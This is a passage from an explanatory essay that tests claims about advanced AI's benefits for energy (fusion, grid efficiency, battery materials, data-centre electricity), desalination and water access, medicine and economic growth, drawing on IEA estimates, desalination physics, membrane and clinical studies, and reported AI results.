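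These are round numbers because nobody has built a commercial tokamak. CFS has raised far more than $800 million without finishing one. It took in $1.8 billion in a single round after its 2021 magnet test and another $1 billion in July 2026, according to Proctor (2026) in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. But a first machine costs more than later copies, and part of that money is for ARC.

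Fusion plants may be easier to license than fission plants were. In 2023 the American nuclear regulator chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which are less strict than those for fission reactors. Each plant will still need a site, a construction permit and a connection to the grid.

Supporters of advanced AI can fairly reply that it would work on all of these problems at once, whereas today's systems mostly help with control and simulation. It could design alloys, lithium systems and cheaper factories, and no law of physics rules out inexpensive fusion. Its designs would still have to survive years of neutron bombardment in a real machine, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten that time. Advanced AI could plausibly bring fusion forward by many years, but it is much harder to see how it could fill the grid with fusion plants within five years of arriving.

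### Gains in the existing energy system

AI can also get more out of existing power stations, grids and buildings. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and better forecasts of wind and sunshine let them waste less renewable power and keep fewer gas plants on standby. A transmission line can carry less current when it is hot, so operators often set a cautious fixed limit. With sensors and AI, they can calculate how much it could safely carry on a cool, windy day.

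Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2025) estimate in an IEA study that such tools could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. This would help because a new line can take four to eight years to build in rich countries. They also report that AI can locate faults quickly enough to shorten power cuts by 30% to 50%.

The same study puts possible electricity savings in buildings at around 300 TWh a year, about as much as Australia and New Zealand generate together. The IEA also estimates that AI could cut energy use by 8% in light industry, such as electronics and machinery, and save up to $110 billion a year by running power plants better.

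All these estimates except the one for power cuts come from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case for 2035. The IEA took AI uses that had worked in case studies and scaled them up to whole sectors, allowing for places that lack the digital infrastructure. It also assumed that companies and governments would overcome many of the current barriers to using AI. The case shows what could happen if adoption went well, and the IEA doesn't present it as a forecast.

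Adoption is not going especially well so far. Spencer and colleagues found no existing momentum that would deliver the savings, and according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, the total effect of these savings "could be marginal" even in 2035. Energy companies told the IEA their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Data is scarce too, as policies on open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption. In rented buildings, the landlord may have to buy the control system while the tenant gets the lower bills. More intelligent AI would help with the shortage of skills, but it wouldn't change who pays for the equipment.

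AI has produced measured energy savings at individual sites. In 2016 DeepMind reported cutting the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. Its researchers later measured savings of about 9% and 13% in trials on two commercial cooling systems. *Real-World Impact of AI in Energy*, from India's Ministry of Power, collects other deployments with measurable results. These cases show that the methods work, but they are a weak basis for estimating global savings because companies tend to start with the most promising buildings and publish the trials that went well.

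### Searching for better materials

Better solar cells and batteries depend partly on finding new materials, and the number of candidates is enormous. In the early twentieth century, chemists at the German company BASF spent over three years testing more than 2,500 catalysts for making ammonia. An AI model can estimate the properties of millions of compounds, so a laboratory only has to make the best few. Researchers at Microsoft and an American national laboratory used AI to screen more than 30 million materials for use in solid-state batteries in less than a week, then made the most promising ones.

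Most possible materials have never been made in a laboratory. Perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, have more than 10 million possible structures, but scientists have made only about 1,000 of them. AI needs examples to learn from, so this shortage also makes its predictions less reliable.

Robots could help researchers make predicted materials faster. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a system drew on more than 24,000 scientific papers to choose recipes, then mixed and heated the ingredients and changed the recipe when an attempt failed. It cut the time from idea to result from weeks to days, and its developers reported making 41 predicted materials. But identifying the materials was harder than making them. In 2024, a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new.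 They attributed the mistaken claims partly to errors in the automated analysis of X-ray measurements.

As of April 2025, Spencer and colleagues knew of no major AI-discovered battery material with clear data behind it. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the steps that follow discovery have changed less. Spencer and colleagues estimate that AI and robots could cut the search for a battery material from years to months, while setting up a supply chain for a new chemistry can take up to a decade. If the search takes three years and the supply chain ten, making the search ten times faster shortens the whole project from 13 years to 10.3.

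AI may bring quicker results in factories that make existing batteries than in the search for new ones. A large battery factory can produce up to 10 billion data points a day, and CATL, the world's biggest battery maker, already uses AI to spot defects in images of its products. Manufacturers that throw away fewer cells can lower their costs without waiting for a new supply chain.

### The electricity that AI uses

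AI runs in data centres, which also handle email, video, banking and most other online services. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total reported in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Electricity demand from data centres grew by 17% during the year, and demand from those built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

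In April the IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. In November, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported the agency's newest projection of roughly 1,000 TWh, based on governments' stated policies. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. The 2025 study's central estimate for 2035 was 1,200 TWh, but its scenarios ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

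The uncertainty comes partly from two opposing trends. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are using AI more, and making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If each task needs a tenth of the energy and people run a hundred times as many, total use rises tenfold. If AI did most research, energy demand could well exceed the IEA's highest figure.

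Data centres also put severe strain on some local grids, which the global share does not show. The 2025 study projected that they would account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. Many developers cannot get a grid connection soon enough, so some plan to burn gas on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Households may pay more where a crowded grid has to build new plants and lines, but prices may fall where a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales.

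### Setting the savings against the use

In an estimate updated in April, the IEA says well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy (roughly 3,600 TWh) in 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if users overcame the barriers. OGN News' *Digital Transformation* reports the IEA's earlier estimate that AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, which would be 4% to 5% of energy-related emissions.

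| | Amount in 2035 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 1,200 TWh (range 700 to 1,700) | Projection, Spencer and colleagues |
| Energy of all kinds saved by AI | About 3,600 TWh | Potential, IEA |
| Emissions from data centres | About 350 million tonnes of CO₂ | Projection, IEA |
| Emissions avoided through AI | 1,400 million tonnes of CO₂ | Potential, OGN News |

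On these figures, AI could save about three times as much energy as data centres use and avoid four times as much carbon dioxide as they emit. This comparison favours AI, because data centres already use this energy, while most of the savings depend on decisions that other people have yet to make. Carbon dioxide is the fairer measure, because the energy saved includes petrol and gas, whereas data centres use electricity. AI would need to deliver a quarter of its potential cuts to offset the emissions of all data centres, including those not used for AI.

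Some of the savings would also lead to new consumption. If driverless cars made travel cheap and easy, people might leave buses and trains for them. AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas at lower cost. Economic growth could have a larger effect than either. The IEA estimates that growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel out the 3% saving. Some of that extra energy would go to things people want, but AI could make the world richer without reducing its energy use.

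On present forecasts, the claim that AI's electricity use makes it a climate disaster is therefore hard to defend. The claim that AI will solve climate change by making everything more efficient is also hard to defend, since even the full potential cut would leave about 95% of energy-related emissions in place. A large effect on the climate would have to come from new or much cheaper sources of clean energy. The savings the IEA estimates also rely only on AI applications that already exist, so they cannot count as a benefit of building more powerful systems.

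### What solar power and batteries would deliver anyway

Clean energy is already growing fast. Solar panels generated about 30 TWh in 2010 and around 2,000 TWh in 2024, doubling their output roughly every two years and four months. Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries both became about 90% cheaper over a similar period, mostly because factories made far more of them and improved with practice. According to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, solar met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, the largest share of any source and the first time solar had led.

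The IEA expects renewable generation to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, with solar providing over 60% of the increase, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Data centres will add about 100 TWh a year to demand over the same period, a tenth of the growth in renewables. Matching one year of solar growth would take about 190 fusion plants of the 400-megawatt size described above, and solar will already be far ahead if the first one opens in the early 2030s.

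Solar power will not meet every energy need. Batteries can store power from afternoon to evening, but storing it from summer to winter would take far more of them, and each would earn money only once a year. Coal will probably still be the world's largest single source of electricity in 2030. Steelmaking, shipping and aviation are harder to run on solar power than homes are. Fusion, cheaper long-term storage and better catalysts for making fuel would be most valuable for these problems, which are also where advanced AI has the best chance of making a difference.

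Even so, cheap solar makes it harder for fusion to compete. New solar farms produce power for roughly $40 per megawatt-hour on average, so on sunny days a fusion plant would struggle to sell its electricity for $100. It could earn more at night and in winter, but it has to pay its investors all year. If the plant ran for half as many hours, each megawatt-hour would have to bring in about $200.

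## Desalination and clean water

Hassabis expects cheap power to ease water shortages too, because a country with a coastline and enough electricity can make fresh water by removing salt from seawater. According to the IEA's *Wired for water*, more than 3 billion people live in areas of high water stress, almost 1 billion more than two decades ago. Desalination supplies less than 1% of the fresh water the world withdraws. Whether advanced AI could help depends on how much cheaper desalination can get and whether its cost is the reason people lack safe water.

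### How reverse osmosis works

More than 80% of the world's desalination capacity uses membranes, mostly in a process called reverse osmosis. Older plants heat the water and collect the vapour, which can take up to ten times as much energy.

When a membrane that blocks salt but not water separates fresh water from seawater, fresh water flows into the seawater by osmosis. Applying pressure to the seawater slows this flow, and the pressure that just stops it is called the osmotic pressure. Higher pressure pushes water from the seawater through the membrane to the fresh side, leaving the salt behind.

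A desalination plant first filters out sand, algae and anything else that could clog its membranes. A pump then raises the seawater to about 60 times atmospheric pressure (60 bar) and forces it along tubes packed with thin plastic membranes. A little under half the water passes through the membranes and comes out fresh. The rest leaves as brine, almost twice as salty as the sea and still under high pressure. The plant adds minerals and disinfectant to the fresh water and usually returns the brine to the sea.

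A reverse osmosis plant pressurises about two cubic metres of seawater for every cubic metre of fresh water it produces, so about half the pumping energy would be lost with the brine. Energy recovery devices prevent most of this loss by transferring the brine's pressure to the incoming seawater. *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology* (Casañas Gonzalez, García Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports that their efficiency has risen from about 75% in the 1980s to about 96% now.

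### The least energy physics allows

The osmotic pressure of seawater is about 27 bar, or 2.7 million pascals. Pushing one cubic metre of water against that pressure takes 2.7 megajoules, or 0.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is what a kettle uses in about 20 minutes.

This figure applies only if the plant takes a tiny share of the seawater it draws in. As fresh water leaves, the salt stays in a smaller volume and the osmotic pressure rises. After a share *r* of the water has gone, the pressure is 27/(1 − *r*) bar. Adding up the energy for each successive drop gives a minimum, per cubic metre of fresh water, of

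0.75 × (−ln(1 − *r*))/*r* kWh.

If the plant recovers half the water, the minimum energy needed is about 1.04 kWh. *Desalination economics* (2020) gives 1.06 for the same case. The limit applies to every method of desalination, including any that a superintelligence could invent.

Real plants need more, partly because most of them pump at one constant pressure. That pressure has to exceed the osmotic pressure of the brine at the far end of the tube, which is 54 bar because the water there is twice as salty. Even with perfect pumps and perfect energy recovery, such a plant would need 1.5 kWh. Real plants also use power to draw in the seawater, filter it and move the finished water.

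Seawater desalination plants use an average of about 3.1 kWh of energy per cubic metre of water, down from 8 in the 1980s, and modern plants use 2.5 to 2.8, according to Teresi, Chiavetta and colleagues in *Renewable energy integration in seawater desalination* (2026). Daleel's *Saudi water innovation sets new Guinness World Records* reports that the Shuaibah 5 plant in Saudi Arabia used 2.34 kWh per cubic metre in April 2025, including 1.7 for separating the salt.

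Saudi Arabia has since announced a record low of 1.55 kWh at Yanbu, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia sets new world record for lowest desalination energy use*. This figure probably covers only salt separation. The Red Sea is saltier than most seas, so removing its salt takes more energy, and a plant using 1.55 kWh in total would have almost nothing left for filtering and pumping.

An average plant could therefore save at most about 2 kWh per cubic metre, or two-thirds of its energy. At 10 cents per kWh, that is worth about 20 cents per cubic metre. The industry has already cut its energy use per cubic metre by more than twice as much since the 1980s.

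Much of the remaining energy saving may not need new inventions. In 2015 David Warsinger of Purdue University developed batch reverse osmosis, in which a plant treats a fixed amount of seawater at a time and raises the pressure only as the water gets saltier. His team later studied 39 plants. Purdue University's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* reports that the best existing methods could cut the energy used above the physical minimum by 69%, and future methods could cut it by 82%.

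For an average plant, those shares would mean about 1.7 and 1.4 kWh. The first figure looks optimistic, since even Shuaibah 5 uses 2.34, and Warsinger has an interest in batch designs. But if the shares are roughly right, future technology would save only about 0.3 kWh more than equipment already available.

### What water would cost if power were free

Teresi and colleagues modelled a plant for Gela, a dry coastal city in Sicily. It would make 12,500 cubic metres of water a day and buy power from the grid at a high price, about 25 cents per kWh.

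| Part of the cost | Dollars per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.83 |
| Building the plant | 0.21 |
| Labour | 0.10 |
| Chemicals | 0.03 |
| Replacing membranes | 0.004 |
| Other running costs | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.22 |

With free electricity, water from the plant planned for Gela would still cost about $0.39. That would be a large saving, but Dubai's Hassyan project has already achieved a total cost of $0.37 while paying for its power. The Hassyan plant runs on renewable energy and is more than 60 times the size of the Gela plant.

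Free power would save less where electricity is already cheap. Casañas Gonzalez and colleagues, two of whom work for a membrane manufacturer, say that some plants produce water for about $0.50, with electricity making up 45% to 55% of the cost, so free power would cut the cost to about $0.25. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Sea Change* puts energy at only 35% of the cost, the same share as capital.

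Capital accounts for even more of the cost of water when a plant runs well below capacity. Some plants in Kuwait run at 30% of capacity, and capital makes up 62% to 77% of the cost of their water. A plant that runs only on solar power, with no battery or grid connection, also has this problem because it has to stop at night. Teresi and colleagues cite an estimate that its capital cost per cubic metre is 2.5 times that of a plant running continuously. A fusion power station could supply a desalination plant day and night, but its electricity would have to be cheap.

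The Gela figures do not include brine disposal as a separate cost. Most of a coastal plant's disposal cost comes from building the outfall, a pipe that carries the brine out to sea and dilutes it. Careless disposal can damage marine life. Inland plants may need evaporation ponds or deep wells, so treating salty groundwater can be harder than its low salt content suggests.

### Why a faster membrane saves little energy

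Membrane designers want a film that lets water through quickly and keeps salt out. These aims conflict. Two simple equations describe what gets through each square metre:

water flow = *A* × (applied pressure − osmotic pressure difference)

salt flow = *B* × (difference in salt concentration).

*A* is the membrane's permeability to water and *B* is its permeability to salt. A looser membrane usually has higher values of both. Seawater contains about 35 grams of salt per litre, so a membrane that blocks 99% of the salt produces water with 0.35 grams per litre, which is fine to drink, while one that blocks 95% produces water with 1.75 grams per litre, which tastes salty.

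Even a membrane that let water through with no resistance would save little energy, because the pump would still have to overcome the osmotic pressure. The Gela plant would take in water with an osmotic pressure of about 29 bar and recover 48% of it, leaving brine at about 56 bar. The plant's design pressure is 60 bar, so a perfect membrane could lower it by only about 4 bar. That would save about 0.1 kWh of the 3.39 kWh the plant needs for each cubic metre, or about 3 cents.

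Higher permeability can also let a plant use fewer membranes, but only up to a point, because salt and dirt build up on a membrane's surface when water passes through it too quickly. Casañas Gonzalez and colleagues found that if a tube contained only high-output membranes, the first two membranes would run above the recommended flow and could clog early.

AI has a better chance of lowering desalination costs through improvements such as more selective or chlorine-tolerant membranes than through faster flow. Mediterranean plants used to need a second round of reverse osmosis to remove boron, which passes through membranes more easily than salt does. A plant in Murcia, Spain, installed membranes that block more boron and met the European limit in a single round. If membranes tolerated chlorine, plants could use it to stop bacteria growing on them.

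### AI in the laboratory and the plant

In *Learning the Path to Ion Separation*, Jeong, Demirel and colleagues (2026) from the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether AI could choose recipes for nanofiltration membranes. These membranes are looser than those used to desalinate seawater, and they block many pollutants and some salts at low pressure.

Chemists make such membranes by bringing together two liquids, one containing amines dissolved in water and the other containing a chemical that reacts with them to form a thin film where the liquids touch. The result depends on the ingredients, their concentrations, the reaction time and the heating that follows, so there are far too many combinations to test.

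The researchers gathered results from 20 years of published experiments. They used 513 examples to train one model to predict how much salt a membrane would block, and 347 to train another to predict its permeability. On examples held back from training, the first model was off by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and the second by an average of 1.2 litres per hour per square metre per bar of pressure.

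The researchers then used inverse design, working backwards from a target permeability. They ran a search program that tried 10,000 recipes on the models to find those that came close to the target and let little salt through. The team made seven of the suggested membranes and tested them with a sodium sulphate solution.

| Target permeability | Measured permeability | Salt blocked | Contains PEI |
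|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 99.4% | No |
| 6 | 1.5 | 98.3% | Yes |
| 6 | 6.0 | 96.4% | No |
| 8 | 8.2 | 98.2% | No |
| 10 | 12.4 | 95.2% | No |
| 12 | 14.7 | 59.2% | Yes |
| 12 | No film formed | – | No |

Four of the seven worked well. Two of the failures contained polyethylenimine (PEI), a long-chain molecule. The models' input described only its repeating unit, so they could not take its length into account. Few published membranes have a permeability near 12, so the models had little training data near that target.

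Jeong and colleagues also found that the permeability model had wrongly learned that hotter curing makes a membrane more permeable. Experiments usually show the opposite. Laboratories that cured at higher temperatures had often done so for less time, and the model couldn't separate the effects of temperature and time. A more intelligent system might have spotted the problem, but it would still have needed new experiments to resolve it.

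The study shows that AI can find workable recipes from a few hundred examples, but not how much time this saves, since experienced chemists might have found similar recipes. The tests were also far from demonstrating seawater desalination. Each used about four square centimetres of membrane at 5 bar, a pressure at which seawater would yield no fresh water.

For comparison, Kuwaiti researchers announced a new desalination membrane in December 2026, and Xinhua's *新型纳米膜有望大幅提升海水淡化效率* (2026) mentions no use of AI. The researchers added metal-organic frameworks (crystals full of tiny pores) to a plastic film. This raised the film's permeability from 2.8 units to between 3.2 and 4.5, and the film still blocked 98% to 99% of the salt.

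The team estimates that the membrane could raise a pilot unit's output about sixfold, from 7.2 cubic metres a day to between 42 and 45. The membrane is at most 1.6 times as permeable as before, so that estimate needs more explanation. The unit uses forward osmosis, in which a concentrated solution draws water through the membrane. Separating the fresh water from that solution is a second step that also takes energy. Still, the membrane shows that materials research continues without AI, so only the progress that AI adds counts as a benefit of AI.

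AI could also help run desalination plants. *An Offline Digital-Twin-Assisted Decision-Support Framework*, a study from August 2026, used machine learning to look for energy-efficient settings as solar power rises and falls. Its models predicted water output and energy use from pressure and flow measurements taken in American experiments on wave-powered desalination. The sunshine data came from Kuwait City. The system used only recorded data, so the study does not show that it can run a real plant.

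The desalination industry is at a similarly early stage in using AI. Bukhary (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the desalination industry in Saudi Arabia*, describes the world's largest producer of desalinated water as still exploring what AI could do. Noreddine Ghaffour, an engineering professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, told Bukhary that success with AI depends on reliable instruments, cybersecurity and engineers who can question a model's output.

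The possible savings are useful but modest. If AI cut the Gela plant's electricity use by 10%, about the saving DeepMind's researchers measured on commercial cooling systems, the cost of the water would fall from $1.22 to $1.14.

### Enough water for everyone who lacks it

UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, meaning water that is available at home when needed and free from contamination. About 106 million of them drink untreated water from rivers, lakes and other surface sources.

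Supplying each of the 2.1 billion people with 100 litres of desalinated water a day, enough for drinking, cooking and washing, would take 210 million cubic metres a day, or about 77 billion a year. At 3.1 kWh per cubic metre, the desalination plants would use about 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is about 0.8% of the roughly 28,600 TWh of electricity the world uses annually, or half of what data centres used in 2025.

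Energy on this scale is not a serious obstacle. Perfect technology would reduce the 240 TWh to about 80, saving less than 0.6% of world electricity. At $0.50 per cubic metre, the water would cost about $18 per person each year before delivery. Building the plants would be harder, because the world would need about three times its present desalination capacity.

Delivering desalinated water could take more energy than producing it. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kWh. Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia, is about 2,300 metres above sea level, so lifting seawater to the city would take more than 6 kWh per cubic metre, twice as much as removing the salt. For most inland towns, treating water from a nearby river or well is far more practical.

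### Pipes, finance and government

A shortage of technology does not seem to be the main obstacle to clean water. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait are among the driest countries, yet they provide almost all their municipal water by desalination. UNICEF finds the widest gaps in water access in poor countries, rural communities and places affected by conflict or weak government. Sub-Saharan Africa had only 1.78% of the desalination market in 2019, against 45% for the Middle East and North Africa, according to the United Nations' *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*.

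Even in a rich country, leaking pipes can waste much of the water a desalination plant produces. Gela's network lost 42% of its water in 2023. At that rate of loss, each cubic metre from the new plant that reached a tap would cost about $2.10 to produce instead of $1.22. AI can help engineers locate leaks, but repairing them still requires funding and crews to dig up the street.

During the 2024 drought, Sicilian households bought water from tanker trucks for more than $8 per cubic metre, about eight times the normal price. The Sicilian city of Gela had its own desalination plant, but it used the older heating method and closed in 2016.

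Finance can affect the cost of desalinated water more than further progress in energy technology. Teresi and colleagues found that adding solar panels and wind turbines to the Gela plant would cut the cost of its water from $1.22 to $0.97. Raising the discount rate, which reflects the cost of finance, from 3% to 7% would add 11 cents to the lower figure. Cutting the cost of solar and wind power by about half, as the study assumes for 2050, would reduce it by only 4 cents. Poor countries often borrow at well above 7%, so cheaper loans could help them more than cheaper solar panels.

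Governments can also reduce the need for new supplies. During a long drought in the 2000s, Southeast Queensland in Australia focused on saving water and cut use per person by 40% over a decade. The Perth region built desalination plants instead. Its water use fell by only about 10%, and the energy needed to supply each unit of water doubled. A reliable water supply also depends on peace. In 2026 an attack on a desalination plant on Iran's Qeshm island affected the supply to 30 villages.

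Advanced AI could help desalination spread by making power cheaper. Expensive power holds desalination back in some places, and Teresi and colleagues name it as one reason Italy has built so little. AI and robots could also make plants and pipes cheaper to build, which would reduce the costs that would remain even if power were free. But desalination is already spreading without advanced AI. Morocco plans to get 60% of its drinking water from the sea by 2030, up from 25% in 2025, and the IEA expects desalination to add 190 TWh to world electricity demand by 2035.

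Nearly free power could make the most difference in farming, which takes about 70% of the 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. Desalinating farming's share would use about 8,700 TWh, or 30% of the world's electricity. Cost would remain a problem even with free power. Growing a tonne of wheat on dry land can take 1,000 cubic metres of water, which would cost $250 at $0.25 per cubic metre, about as much as the wheat sells for. Farmers could afford desalinated water for tomatoes long before grain, unless desalination plants also became much cheaper to build.

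### The water that AI uses

Critics such as the columnist Lance Ulanoff object that AI itself uses a lot of water. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and each litre evaporated removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. If every data centre had relied entirely on this method in 2025, they would have evaporated about 0.7 billion cubic metres of water to remove the heat from the 485 TWh of electricity they used.

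The figure of 0.7 billion cubic metres is a rough upper limit for cooling, because many sites use air or sealed loops of liquid instead. It leaves out the water that cooling towers drain away to stop minerals building up and the water that power stations evaporate to supply the electricity. It is about 0.05% of the fresh water that people consume each year, and about 1% of what the 2.1 billion people in the example would need.

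The effect on one town can be much greater. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year and relied on evaporation for cooling would use about 3,600 cubic metres of water a day, the same amount as 13,000 people in Gela. In a dry area with no spare supply, residents would have good reason to object.

On the coast, the company could instead desalinate all the water its data centre evaporates, which would add only about 0.5% to the centre's electricity use. Inland, it could choose a cooling system that evaporates less water, though that often takes more electricity.

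## Health, incomes and poverty

Energy and water matter mainly because they help people live longer and better. Supporters also expect advanced AI to improve health and incomes more directly, through new medicines and faster economic growth. The medical forecasts can already be compared with some trials, but the economic forecasts are still based almost entirely on models and guesses.

### Forecasts for medicine

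Amodei makes the most specific forecasts. In the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, he expects scientists to learn how to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most genetic disease and most mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, and that lifespan could double to 150 years. He says he had no rigorous method for making the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

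The forecasts follow from his idea of a compressed 21st century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in 100 years. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years, so his cancer forecast requires more than a century of progress at the current rate.

The forecast for lifespan is much bolder. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei regards another doubling as "on trend". But he acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and there are few of those left to prevent in rich countries. An adult's risk of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. This gives a rule of thumb for what cures could add:

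years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / share of the death risk that remains).

Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in rich countries, but eliminating it would add less than three years to life expectancy. Removing nine-tenths of the risk of death at every age would add about 27 years. To add 75 years, doctors would have to cut that risk to about one part in 660 of its present level. Curing diseases one at a time would fall far short of that, so the forecast depends on slowing ageing.

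Much longer human lives may be possible. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. Rats live for only about three years, so researchers soon learn whether a drug has worked, but a human trial could take decades unless scientists find a reliable way to measure how fast a person is ageing. Amodei thinks such a measure may be the most important missing tool, though he doesn't claim that very long lives are certain to be biologically possible.

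He also accepts that some rare cancers may persist, that doctors may be unable to reverse the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's, and that even a very good drug would need about a year to get through development and trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistical theory supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients.

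His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months to win approval. But COVID was spreading fast, so researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Researchers testing a drug that prevents Alzheimer's have to wait for untreated people to develop the disease, however well the drug works.

### Tests on patients and simulated cases

AI has done well in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, described in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for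 them.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this difference was statistically significant and that 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, according to HealthDay (2026). That is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance.

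These percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. AI therefore helped radiologists find nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra tumours may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced years later or never caused harm, so it is too early to know how many lives the AI saved. The labour savings are clearer, with interim results showing a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer.

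A test of diagnosis found a much bigger difference, but it did not involve real patients. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that uses several language models to simulate a panel of doctors. The system asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. It solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. However, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* notes that the physicians had to work without colleagues or reference materials.

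The cases also came from curated records, whereas real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly. Nobody can tell from the score how many more patients would recover with the system's help.

### From a finding to a drug

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a discovery in basic biology. About 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and identified an enzyme located beside a series of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern like the one that led scientists to CRISPR. Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction.

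Many biologists were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the enzyme was already known and that only the pattern around it was supposed to be new. One biologist wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own experts do not know what the system does. CRISPR was known long before anyone used it for gene editing, which suggests that the critics have a point.

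There is also a dispute about who made the discovery first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the team there had already made "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The team had shared its unpublished work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

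If the Copenhagen team was first, the agents would still have shown how quickly AI can do this kind of search. But the world would have had the finding without them, so the additional benefit would be small.

Claude's work on protein design is closer to medicine. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment with binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. Two Claude models chose where to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. Outside laboratories found that the designs worked on 14 of 15 targets. Protein engineers have typically needed months for each target. In one version of the experiment, the models worked for 48 hours with the equivalent of about 260 high-end chips. But a drug also has to reach the right tissue, avoid dangerous side effects and make patients better.

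A few drugs that computers helped to design have been through such tests. In June 2025, the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of an AI-designed drug in 71 people with a fatal lung-scarring disease. After 12 weeks, patients on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people, so the true effect is very uncertain.

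In December 2025, the drugmaker Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large tests that usually come before approval. Chemists had found the compound using software that combines machine learning with physics simulations, so it is only partly an AI success. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. To show whether AI improves those odds, researchers would need to follow dozens of AI-designed drugs until each is approved or abandoned.

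### Effects on growth so far

AI has affected the American economy mainly through companies' spending on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's economic model. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. But about three-quarters of that spending went on imports, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

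These gains are little evidence for or against the argument from AI's benefits, because building data centres would raise GDP for a while even if the AI inside them were useless. The promised gains have to come from higher productivity, meaning more output from the same work and equipment. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

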